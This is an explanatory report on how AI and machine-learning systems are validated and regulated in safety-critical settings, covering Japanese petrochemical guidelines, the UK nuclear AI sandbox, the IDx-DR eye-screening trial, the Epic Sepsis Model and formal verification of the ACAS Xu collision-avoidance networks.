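A company can either meet an internal requirement or explain why it doesn't apply. Some flexibility is necessary because one checklist has to cover photographs, pipe walls and whole plants. But without an outside examiner, a weak explanation may go unchallenged, as can also happen with safety cases.

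The levels describe how carefully a company has worked but don't guarantee a failure rate. Two early-warning systems could both meet the requirements for risk level 0.2 even if one misses 5% of failures and the other 40%. The Liaison Council warns that a model with risk level 1 does not automatically qualify as SIL 1, which requires conformity with IEC 61508. The Council leaves hardware faults, cyber security, other software and operating procedures to other standards.

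The guidelines set no universal limit on errors, which is defensible because an acceptable miss rate depends on what else protects the plant. The owner and the vendor can agree on numerical targets once they have seen the data and early results. The guidelines would be better if they required both parties to record a target for risk avoidance, the measured miss rate and the number of independent cases behind it. A later reader could then see whether a model that detected every past failure had been tested on three failures or 300.

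The guidelines only partly solve the original problem. An owner can now justify using AI on an important distillation column, but mainly by ensuring that the column's safety doesn't depend much on the model. That restriction is sensible because a few past failures provide so little evidence. It also means that the owner who would trust AI only where its mistakes hardly mattered was nearly right.

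### Use since 2021

FDMA's summary of the revision reports wider adoption since November 2020 but gives no number of companies. METI's report records 1,396 advance registrations for an online seminar on the guidelines in January 2021, which shows interest but not use. The seven published examples came from government-supported trials, so they don't show how many companies would do the work without that support.

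Kawai, Onodera and colleagues, in *原子力分野のAI品質に係る基本的な考え方の開発*, based a draft approach to AI in nuclear plants on this method and added a simple assessment of risk avoidance. Several of them work at the Mitsubishi Research Institute, which also helped prepare the petrochemical guidelines. Nuclear companies are similarly cautious about where they use AI. Fukuhara, in *Development of Pipe Wall Thinning Prediction Method Using AI*, reports that they have not yet applied it to systems directly related to safety, such as reactor control and protection, but increasingly use it for tasks such as preventive maintenance.

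AIST had published the fourth edition of its own guideline by the end of 2023. The March 2021 plant guidelines take their internal requirements unchanged from the first edition, so a company that uses them should also check what AIST has changed since.

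## AI in British nuclear installations

Every nuclear installation in Britain needs a safety case, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses, whereas Japan's petrochemical guidelines don't require anyone outside the company to examine an assessment. The British operator has to show that it has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable over the installation's whole life.

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the operator, so an operator may use a trained model if it can justify doing so. Inspectors usually compare a proposal with established good practice, but there is little established practice for AI. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), there are few examples of AI in operational use at nuclear sites, particularly for functions related to safety.

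### What three regulators agreed in 2024

ONR and its Canadian and American counterparts, the CNSC and the NRC, set out shared principles in *Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications* (2024). They sort AI systems by how much a failure could affect safety or security and by how independently the system acts:

| | A person can check the output before anyone uses it | The system acts with little or no time for a check |
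|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | More freedom in how operators use it | Operators must keep the model up to date and watch for declining performance |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Every output needs robust checking | The AI must work properly, or sturdier equipment must limit the harm |

The three regulators favour the simplest technology that can do the task, with several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on a single layer. If no standard covers an AI system, the operator should apply the closest existing standards and find other ways to address the gaps.

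These principles are neither requirements nor official guidance. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the other two may still reject it.

### Welds and waste in a sandbox

ONR and the Environment Agency ran a first AI sandbox in 2023. A second, from September 2025 to March 2026, examined more detailed proposals. It received £260,000 from the government, according to the Nuclear Industry Association. HSE and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator took part, with contributions from the University of York and the testing company TÜV SÜD.

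Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station brought proposals for inspecting welds. Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which clean up old nuclear sites, brought proposals for handling waste. All the models would be frozen.

| Task | What the model does | Who or what checks it | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting welds | Looks for defects in radiographs | A radiographer reviews every film with a defect that needs action, but only samples the rest | Find 90% of such defects, with 95% confidence |
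| Filling waste skips | Estimates how runny radioactive sludge is from video of falling drops | Qualified staff decide how full to fill the skip | Be right on at least two of every three drops |
| Sorting waste | Recognises particular items | A gamma detector without AI measures the items the model picks out | Put nothing in the wrong category, as staff manage now |

The expected savings range from about £20 million for the welds on a typical new power station to more than £400 million for sorting. Automation could also keep people away from radiation.

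In a series of workshops, regulators and companies drafted mock safety arguments around three claims: that an AI system's requirements are adequate, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. They discussed what evidence each claim would need and compared the AI with conventional methods. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to have enough in-house expertise to judge a supplier's model, because they remain legally accountable for it.

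The regulators found no fundamental reason why the proposals would conflict with existing rules. Whether each proposal is safe enough will depend on its detailed design. The conclusion is modest because the project consisted of discussions and the sludge model had no training data yet. ONR (2026) states that the findings are not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team will make any future decisions. ONR plans to review progress with the companies in early 2027.

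ONR lists no union or other worker organisation among the participants, although radiographers and waste operators would have to work with these systems. The targets are public, but the only measured result in ONR's summary is the sorting model's detection performance, about 80%.

### What the targets leave open

The weld target, which is the current industry standard for inspection, requires 29 independent cases without a miss, as SIL 1 does for a model that predicts plant failures. Testing that many cases is feasible for welds because a company can make defective ones on purpose.

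The weld system uses two models in sequence. The first finds defects, and the second selects those that need action. If each handles 90% of the serious defects correctly and their errors are independent, the pair flags only 81% for action. The company therefore has to test the models together.

The developers train and test the models only on images of defects, so the tests can't show how many sound welds the system would flag, and therefore how much work the radiographer would have left.

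Checking a sample of the cleared films is a weak safeguard against occasional misses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 films show a serious defect and the system misses ten of them. If the radiographer re-examines one cleared film in 20, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the ten.

The consequences of a mistake in sorting waste depend on which items the model picks out. If it picks low-level items out of more radioactive waste, the gamma detector catches any that are too radioactive, and a low-level item the model misses only takes up expensive storage. If it picks the more radioactive items out of low-level waste, an item it misses never reaches the detector and may go to the wrong disposal site. ONR's summary doesn't make clear which arrangement the companies intend.

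### Why the evidence for ordinary software doesn't transfer

ONR also published *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study of the engineering problem by Adelard, a safety consultancy owned by NCC Group. The cover does not name the authors, but the bibliography of Adelard's companion report, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), lists them as Nick Chozos, Luke Emmet, Gareth Fletcher and Luke Hinde.

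ONR commissioned the study as research, which helps its inspectors form their own judgements but doesn't set policy. In its report on the sandbox, ONR says the research found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. ONR adds its own, more hopeful view that suitable design of the surrounding system may allow an adequate safety demonstration in some applications.

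British nuclear practice requires the developers of a computer-based safety system to show that they built it well at every stage, and requires independent assessors to examine the result. Both kinds of evidence are weaker when the system uses a trained model.

As with the hand detector, nobody can trace a weld model's parameters back to a requirement, so an inspector can't check whether the model learned what its developers intended. It might have learned to recognise a contractor's label on the film instead of a crack, just as the fish detector learned to recognise fingers.

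Independent tests of a machine-learning model do not give the same assurance between test points as tests of a conventional program. To test a conventional program that shuts down a process at 350 °C, an engineer might try 349, 350 and 351 °C, with little need to try 200 °C because the same line of code handles every temperature. A model, however, might find cracks 3 mm and 5 mm long but miss one of 4 mm, and Adelard notes that errors can occur far from the cases engineers would expect to be difficult.

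Correcting an error is harder too, because retraining can make previously correct answers wrong. Even the order of the training images can affect the result, so Adelard expects any change to the data or training to require complete revalidation. The sandbox participants thought some changes would need less. That seems reasonable when the model stays the same. For instance, a company that replaces a film scanner could rescan its test welds and compare the results.

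For all but the simplest uses, Adelard concludes, nobody can currently show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional software. The safety case has to rest on one of these claims instead:

- The system can tolerate a wrong output without creating a hazard.
- Other equipment or people prevent the hazard.
- The AI removes more risk than it adds, and the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

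### From a wrong output to a safe state

Adelard's examples of conventional limits include interlocks on the valves of a cooling system. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a tank of radioactive liquid produces heat and must stay below 70 °C. A model adjusts the cooling-water valve to avoid wasting water.

1. After maintenance, the model receives an unfamiliar combination of readings and orders the valve to close to 10%. The tank needs it 50% open.
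2. A conventional limiter prevents any setting below 40%, so the valve stops there. The tank still warms by half a degree a minute, starting from 50 °C.
3. At 55 °C an alarm sounds. An operator could now take over from the model, but suppose nobody does.
4. At 60 °C, a separate temperature switch cuts the power to the valve's motor. A spring opens the valve fully, and the model can no longer move it.
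5. The tank warms for another four minutes, reaches 62 °C and then cools. This is the safe state.
6. Staff keep the valve fully open while they investigate. The model still contains the error, so they must restrict its use, or retrain and retest it, before reconnecting it.

The safety claim depends on the switch, the spring and the water supply. Engineers can calculate how often these fail without knowing anything about the model. A tighter limiter that kept the valve at 50% or above would have prevented the warming altogether, but the model could then have saved less water.

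The model's reliability still matters in one respect, which is how often its errors trigger the switch and spring. Suppose the switch and spring fail once in 1,000 demands. If the errors occur once a year, the tank overheats about once in 1,000 years. If they occur every week, it overheats about once in 19 years. The operator therefore needs some evidence of how often these errors occur, though three years without one would support a claim of less than one a year.

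Even an AI system that only gives advice can increase the demand on a reactor's safety systems. The three regulators describe one that recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. If the turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, the reactor has to shut down more often too, and each shutdown relies on those safety systems.

### How much credit can the AI earn?

In a safety case, an operator takes credit for a safeguard by counting how much it reduces risk. The operator takes no such credit for the tank's model. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe within limits of this kind, so the operator still has to show that the model is useful enough to justify having it.

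This trade-off is acceptable for a model that saves water. It is less satisfactory if the operator wants AI to make the plant safer, but there are some ways to do that without relying heavily on the model.

One reason to use AI is to take people out of danger. The three regulators give the example of AI handling hazardous material in a glove box, a sealed cabinet where people normally work through built-in gloves. The benefit is that workers avoid radiation, and the AI needs to be only good enough not to damage the cabinet or create worse work for people. If freeing a stuck robot exposes someone to as much radiation as 20 shifts of the manual job, the robot is worthwhile only when it gets stuck less than once in 20 shifts.

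A model that can trigger a shutdown but can't prevent one can also add a layer of protection. If it misses a leak, the conventional protection still works. But the operator can take credit for this layer only by showing how many leaks it detects, which is hard because real leaks are rare. False alarms also stop the plant and make its protection operate unnecessarily.

The weld system is different because it takes over most of a radiographer's job. Under the proposal, only a small sample of the films it clears is checked again. Later layers of protection may limit the harm from a leaking weld, but the inspection depends on the model. The model's miss rate therefore needs the same proof as the radiographer's did, and the limits that work for the cooling valve can't replace that proof.

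Adelard's route map proposes starting with systems that hardly affect safety, then moving to those that conventional equipment can limit. It suggests that the first AI for functions with low reliability requirements could be acceptable within one to five years, and that critical uses, such as in control rooms, might take three to ten. These are estimates for research planning, and Adelard considers the industry still early in the initial phase.

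### When the surrounding protection fails

The calculation for the tank assumes that the temperature switch is independent of the model. Suppose both use the same thermometer, and it starts to read 15 °C too low. The model reduces the cooling because the tank seems cool, and the switch acts only when the real temperature reaches 75 °C, above the limit. If one in ten of the model's yearly errors has this cause, the tank overheats about once in ten years instead of once in 1,000.

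A separate thermometer, preferably of a different type, would largely solve this. The gamma detector in the waste proposal is better still because it measures something a camera can't detect. Adelard currently advises against relying heavily on monitors that are trained to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Some tasks also have no safe action equivalent to opening the valve. A vehicle carrying waste can stop when its sensors fail, but if it stops in a highly radioactive area, someone may have to go in and fetch it. Once a waste item has gone into the wrong container and on to disposal, no switch can reverse the decision. The best available precaution is to treat every doubtful item as the more radioactive kind. That is safe, but if one item in five is doubtful, much of the expected saving could disappear.

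The human check is probably the easiest layer to overestimate. The staff who fill the sludge skips make the final decision, but if they can't judge the sludge without the model, they can only accept its answer. Adelard considers that operators must, in a sense, be able to do the task themselves to take responsibility for the result. ONR also expects safety cases to address gradual skill loss. A radiographer who mostly sees films that the model has already flagged gets little practice at finding a faint crack in a film that looks clean.

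An operator could measure how well the radiographer's check works by secretly adding films with known defects to the sample of cleared films. If the radiographer finds 27 out of 30, the check is working. If the number falls to 15 after a year, the operator should assume in the safety case that the radiographer will catch only about half of the missed defects in the sample, and none of those outside it.

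## Medical devices: an eye-screening system and a sepsis alarm

In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised IDx-DR after a trial with 900 patients. The system uses a trained model to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and no doctor has to check its answer. The British weld proposal would similarly let a model replace an expert's reading, roughly speaking, but for radiographs of welds.

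Also in 2018, the health-software company Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model. It warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without a comparable trial, and independent researchers later found it much less accurate than Epic had reported.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, and treatment works best if it starts early. Fewer than half of American patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR is meant to reach the rest at primary care clinics. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and the system reports either whether it has detected more than mild disease or that it needs better pictures. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist. A missed case is the dangerous error, because the patient may not have another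 check for a year.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the eye-screening system at ten primary care sites in 2017 (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). The participants were adults with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinal disease. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.

A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin provided the reference standard, the best available answer against which to judge the system. Certified photographers took three-dimensional pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina as the system's own images, and made a scan that shows swelling. Three experienced readers graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the system's result.

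IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial but could not adjust the system or look at the results while the trial was running. An outside company kept the frozen model and all its outputs until the data were final, and a second managed the data and audited the sites. The researchers had discussed the design and the statistical tests with the FDA and fixed the pass marks for sensitivity and specificity in advance.

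| | Level the trial had to rule out | Level the designers expected | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (diseased patients detected) | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (others correctly cleared) | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The system detected 173 of 198 patients with more than mild disease and wrongly flagged 65 of 621 without it. The percentages in the table come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the rates these counts give. Abràmoff and colleagues write in their abstract that the system exceeded a sensitivity endpoint of 85%. But the interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial shows only that sensitivity is above 75%.

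IDx-DR still compares well with ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly, who found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard in earlier studies. Most of the cases IDx-DR missed were less urgent. It detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight, and 47 of 51 when patients with swelling visible only on the scan were included.

### The patients left out of the result

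These figures exclude 73 of the 892 participants who completed every step. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the result as if the system had been wrong about every one of these, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7%, still above the 75% limit.

The system rejected the photographs of the other 33 patients, even after repeated attempts and eye drops to widen the pupils. Ten of these patients had the disease, and counting them as missed would lower sensitivity to about 83%. A clinic can send patients with rejected photographs to a specialist, so a rejection is much safer than a false all-clear, but the system has not screened them.

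The missing patients also differed from those in the analysis. Nearly half had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of the others. Black participants made up 47% of the missing group and 28% of those analyzed. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but in a simple comparison of those two shares, a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in 1,000. Accuracy among the analyzed patients did not differ significantly by race, but that can't show whether the system more often fails to give a result for some groups.

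An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall of about ten points to a stricter reference standard, pictures taken by novices, and a less selected group of patients. The choice of standard can make an even larger difference. In a Dutch test, the same device had a sensitivity of 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another (summarised in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*).

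The system is now sold as LumineticsCore, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. Its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. The company also accepts contractual liability for the system's results, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. That liability gives the company a direct financial reason to care about missed cases.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

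Sepsis needs quick treatment, but it is hard to recognise early. Epic's model is an advisory system that calculates a risk score from a patient's electronic record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic developed it with data from 405,000 patient encounters.

In 2021, researchers in Michigan published a test on 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model gave these results:

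- It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total.
- It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%.
- About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.
- It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

The researchers also measured discrimination, which is how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without. For a random pair of patients, one from each group, the model gives the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

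Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders antibiotics, a score that rises at 2.15 pm may look accurate but gives the doctor no new information. The Michigan researchers therefore excluded scores generated after the clinician had acted.

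A later study limited the sepsis model to data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. The model was then no more accurate than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). It had apparently learned to detect signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration without the tuning a hospital would normally do. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers' threshold was suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

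Hospitals do need different thresholds for different staff, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds already missed, and the 63% figure doesn't depend on the threshold. The 183 patients are a real potential benefit, but the alarm flagged about 38 stays for each of them. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition of sepsis, but disputed whether that definition was useful to hospitals.

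Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies, one covering nine hospitals, and estimates the first model's discrimination at 65%, though results varied greatly between sites.

Epic released a second version in August 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Hospitals can also retrain this version on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the sites, they chose a threshold for each that detected 60% of sepsis cases.

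| Health system | Discrimination | Score threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. But Michigan would have missed far more than 40% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37. The last column shows patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. The model can't score them reliably, so the researchers excluded them. Counting them as missed would reduce the share detected at Michigan from 60% to about 42%, although doctors may already suspect sepsis in some of them.

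The result also depends on whether hospital stays or individual scores are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports discrimination of 86% when each stay counts once, but 62% when every score counts separately. Counting by score also gave about 24 false alerts for each true one. Staff receive individual alerts, so the 62% figure is closer to what they experience at work. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make each one more accurate.

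The researchers did not test whether the model saves lives. They report that, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first, despite four years of poor results.

### What FDA reviews

FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, although the law excludes some software functions. The intended use sets the limits of the authorisation. IDx-DR is authorised for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. The authorisation does not cover other eye diseases, and a negative result does not rule them out. In the trial, the system failed to flag six of 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma.

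Devices fall into three classes, from class I for the lowest risk to class III for the highest. Many simple devices need no review before sale. For the others there are three main routes to market, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) also describes:

| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already on the market | It is substantially equivalent to that device |
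| De Novo | A new type in class I or II | It is reasonably safe and effective under the controls that FDA sets for the type |
| Premarket approval | Class III | It is reasonably safe and effective, with the most demanding evidence |

IDx-DR was the first device of its kind, so it went through FDA's De Novo pathway. A 510(k) submission does not always require a trial with patients, and a manufacturer may be able to show equivalence with stored images instead. Such a test would leave out the novice photographers and rejected pictures that lowered IDx-DR's results. FDA wants test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from different sites.

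After a device is authorised, the public can normally read a summary of the evidence for it, with trade secrets removed. Patients can therefore find out more about a device such as IDx-DR than carpenters can about the hand detector on a panel saw.

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, and FDA publishes many of these reports. If a device is defective, the manufacturer may have to recall it, which for software often means installing a correction. Both procedures depend on someone noticing the error. When the eye-screening system misses a patient's disease, the patient appears healthy until a specialist examines them. FDA therefore asks manufacturers who plan updates how they will track misdiagnoses that don't count as adverse events. For the same reason, having few recalls is weak evidence that a device is accurate, especially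 if nobody has tested it on patients.

The rules for newer systems are still developing. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The nuclear regulators sort AI systems in much the same way. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

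### How a manufacturer can update a model without a new review

A significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new submission, which would be slow for a model retrained every few months. American law therefore lets FDA authorise future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance.

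One example in the 2024 edition is an intensive-care alarm. A model analyses signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm, and the alarm sounds when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The numbers below are invented, because FDA's example leaves them blank.

1. **The permitted change.** The plan allows retraining on more data of the same kind to reduce false alarms. It states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
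2. **The test protocol.** The plan specifies how the company will collect new patient data, keep the test cases away from the developers, determine which patients were really unstable, and compare the new model with both the original and the latest version.
3. **The acceptance limits.** The original alarm detects 90% of unstable episodes. The new one must have significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity may be at most three percentage points lower than the original's, so the test has to rule out anything below 87%.
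4. **The assessment of risks.** The company explains what could go wrong with each change, including unintended bias, and what all the planned changes could do together.
5. **The update.** The retrained model detects 1,780 of 2,000 test episodes, or 89%, and gives fewer false alarms. The lower end of the 95% interval is about 87.5%, so it passes. The company records the results, updates the instructions, tells hospitals what has changed and installs the new model without another submission.

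Whether an update passes depends on the number of test cases as well as the limit. If the company had used only 200 episodes and the model had detected 178, its sensitivity would also be 89%, but the interval would extend down to about 84%, so the update would fail. The company would then have to record the failure and keep the old model, unless it found that the cause was unrelated to the plan and repeated the test.

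Comparing each version with the original also prevents a gradual decline. If each update could lose three percentage points of sensitivity relative to the previous version, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 75% without breaking the limit.

If the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, the company can't advertise that ability under the plan, because the plan includes no tests for predictions. It needs a new submission. It also needs one to use the alarm for a different group of patients, or to judge the test cases by a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. A company that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally, and FDA can go to court to have the device seized.

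The plan must also cover what happens after the update. FDA asks how the company will detect worse performance in particular groups of patients and whether it can restore the previous version. FDA is also willing to consider models that update themselves, though it recommends fixed limits on how far they can change.

### What workplaces could copy

The IDx-DR trial suggests a better way to test the hand detector on a panel saw. BGHM and IFA could define the intended use, including the types of glove and lighting, and publish the minimum detection rate before testing. An outside company could hold the frozen model and the results, so that the manufacturer couldn't adjust the model after seeing which hands it missed. The report would also account for every hand approach left out of the analysis, such as one made while a camera was dirty. These steps require no new technology and would cost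 little compared with developing the detector.

Outside validation matters as much for a building-site camera as for a sepsis alarm. The same sepsis model needed a threshold of 14 at one hospital and 37 at another, so there is little reason to expect one camera setting to suit every site. Hospital records show which patients developed sepsis whether or not the model gave an alert, so independent researchers could count the cases it missed. A building site rarely has a comparable record of everyone who walked behind a lorry, which makes a camera's misses harder to count.

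Change plans would fit workplace systems well. Altendorf enlarged its hand detector's dataset to reduce unnecessary blade drops, the same kind of change as was made to the intensive care alarm. A plan agreed at the first type examination could have specified how many hands the new version had to detect and who would repeat the tests. European machinery law already calls for the original risk assessment to cover planned updates, but for most machines no outside body reviews the acceptance limits in advance.

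The trial's statistics are much harder to copy. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that they needed 149 patients with the disease, and they found 198 in about seven months because roughly a quarter of the participants had it. If one worker in 10,000 has a particular kind of serious accident each year, a company with 1,000 workers would need almost 1,500 years to collect 149 cases, and it can't cause accidents for a test. It can stage approaches to a saw with the blade removed, but it can't stage the slow failure of a reactor vessel.

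Workplaces often need far lower miss rates too. Missing about one case in eight is acceptable for eye screening because many patients would otherwise have no examination, and the disease usually progresses slowly enough for a later check to find a missed case. If a hand detector were the only protection at a saw, missing one hand in eight would be intolerable. Showing that it misses fewer than one hand in 10,000 would take more than 30 times as many independent hand approaches as the IDx-DR trial had patients.

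## Aircraft: collision avoidance with neural networks

No matter how many trials a model passes, the results only put an upper bound on its error rate. For a few small models, researchers have proved that a particular error never occurs for any input in a stated range. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

ACAS Xu uses the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, to give one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or turn left or right at either 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. A wrong advisory can turn the aircraft towards the intruder. Unlike stopping a press, switching the system off doesn't create a safe state, because both aircraft keep moving.

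### A table too large for the aircraft

The original design contains no machine learning. Its developers described an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain results, and a computer scored each advisory on how well it would avoid a collision without needless turns. In flight, the system looks up these scores in a table and gives the advisory with the best score.

The scores depend on seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with 120 million combinations of these. Each combination has five scores, so the table holds 600 million numbers and needs more than 2 GB, even after the developers had thinned it by a factor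 of 180. A modern computer can easily store that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. To fit on older hardware, the table would have to shrink to less than about 120 MB.

Julian and colleagues trained a neural network of only 2.4 MB to reproduce the table's scores. With ordinary training, the network gave the same advisory as the table in 72% to 74% of the situations that called for a turn, because the two best scores are often close and a small error can reverse their order. When the researchers penalised such reversals more heavily, agreement rose to between 90% and 94%.

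In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on one. The researchers attribute the better results to the network's smooth output between grid points, where the table jumps from one entry to the next.

### Proving that an error can't occur

A later prototype divides the work among 45 small networks, which together need less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even without a failure, those simulations would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 500,000 for encounters of the same kind.

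One property checked with a solver called Reluplex is that the networks never give "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance, speed and heading. Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input within those ranges for which "clear of conflict" has the best score. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the ranges, including the infinitely many between grid points.

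This is possible because each of a network's 300 hidden nodes adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. As long as every node's sum stays on the same side of zero, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its highest and lowest values over a range of inputs.

Take an invented network with one input, the distance d in kilometres, and one hidden node, h = max(0, d − 1). The network gives the advisory with the lower penalty, and the penalty for "clear" minus the penalty for "turn" is 3 − 2h. To check that the network never gives "clear" between 0 and 2 km, the solver needs two cases:

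- Up to 1 km, h is 0 and the difference is 3.
- From 1 to 2 km, h is d − 1 and the difference is 5 − 2d, which falls from 3 to 1.

The difference is positive in both cases, so two short calculations have shown that turning has the lower penalty at every distance in the range. If the range went up to 3 km, the difference would become negative beyond 2.5 km, and the solver could report 2.6 km as a counterexample.

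A network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ such cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids nearly all of them by splitting a node into two cases only when it has to, and by identifying nodes that can't change sides within the range. For one of the two properties about an intruder directly ahead, it made 52,080 splits across 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network. The 42 proofs took just under eight hours in total.

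| Property | Checks | Proved | Violated | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the penalty for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear" (two versions) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Six properties of single networks | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

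The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the requirement was wrong, which can happen in any formal proof. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so "clear" can rank last even when the intruder is far away. A manufacturer that drops a requirement after its model has failed it should record the reason, since an auditor can't otherwise tell whether the requirement was mistaken or just inconvenient.

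The violation in the last row was a real error. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should either repeat that advisory or give "clear". Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct this by retraining. Retraining changes the parameters, so the retrained network would need new proofs.

The proofs have two limits. First, Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. It monitors the rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. Second, the properties concern only single advisories. An aircraft receives a new advisory every few moments, and a series of individually reasonable turns might still end in a collision. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that there was no proof that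 the 45 networks prevent every collision.

### Falling back to the table

If a network can't match the table everywhere, the aircraft can carry the parts of the table where it doesn't. This hybrid is called a safety net. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe how an earlier study built one:

1. The researchers divided the possible inputs into boxes, each covering a small range of every variable.
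2. For each box, verification programs checked whether every advisory the network could give there agreed with the table.
3. Where the programs couldn't confirm agreement, the researchers stored the table's entries for that box.
4. In flight, the software would first check whether the current situation falls in a stored box. If it does, the software uses the table's advisory, and otherwise the network's.

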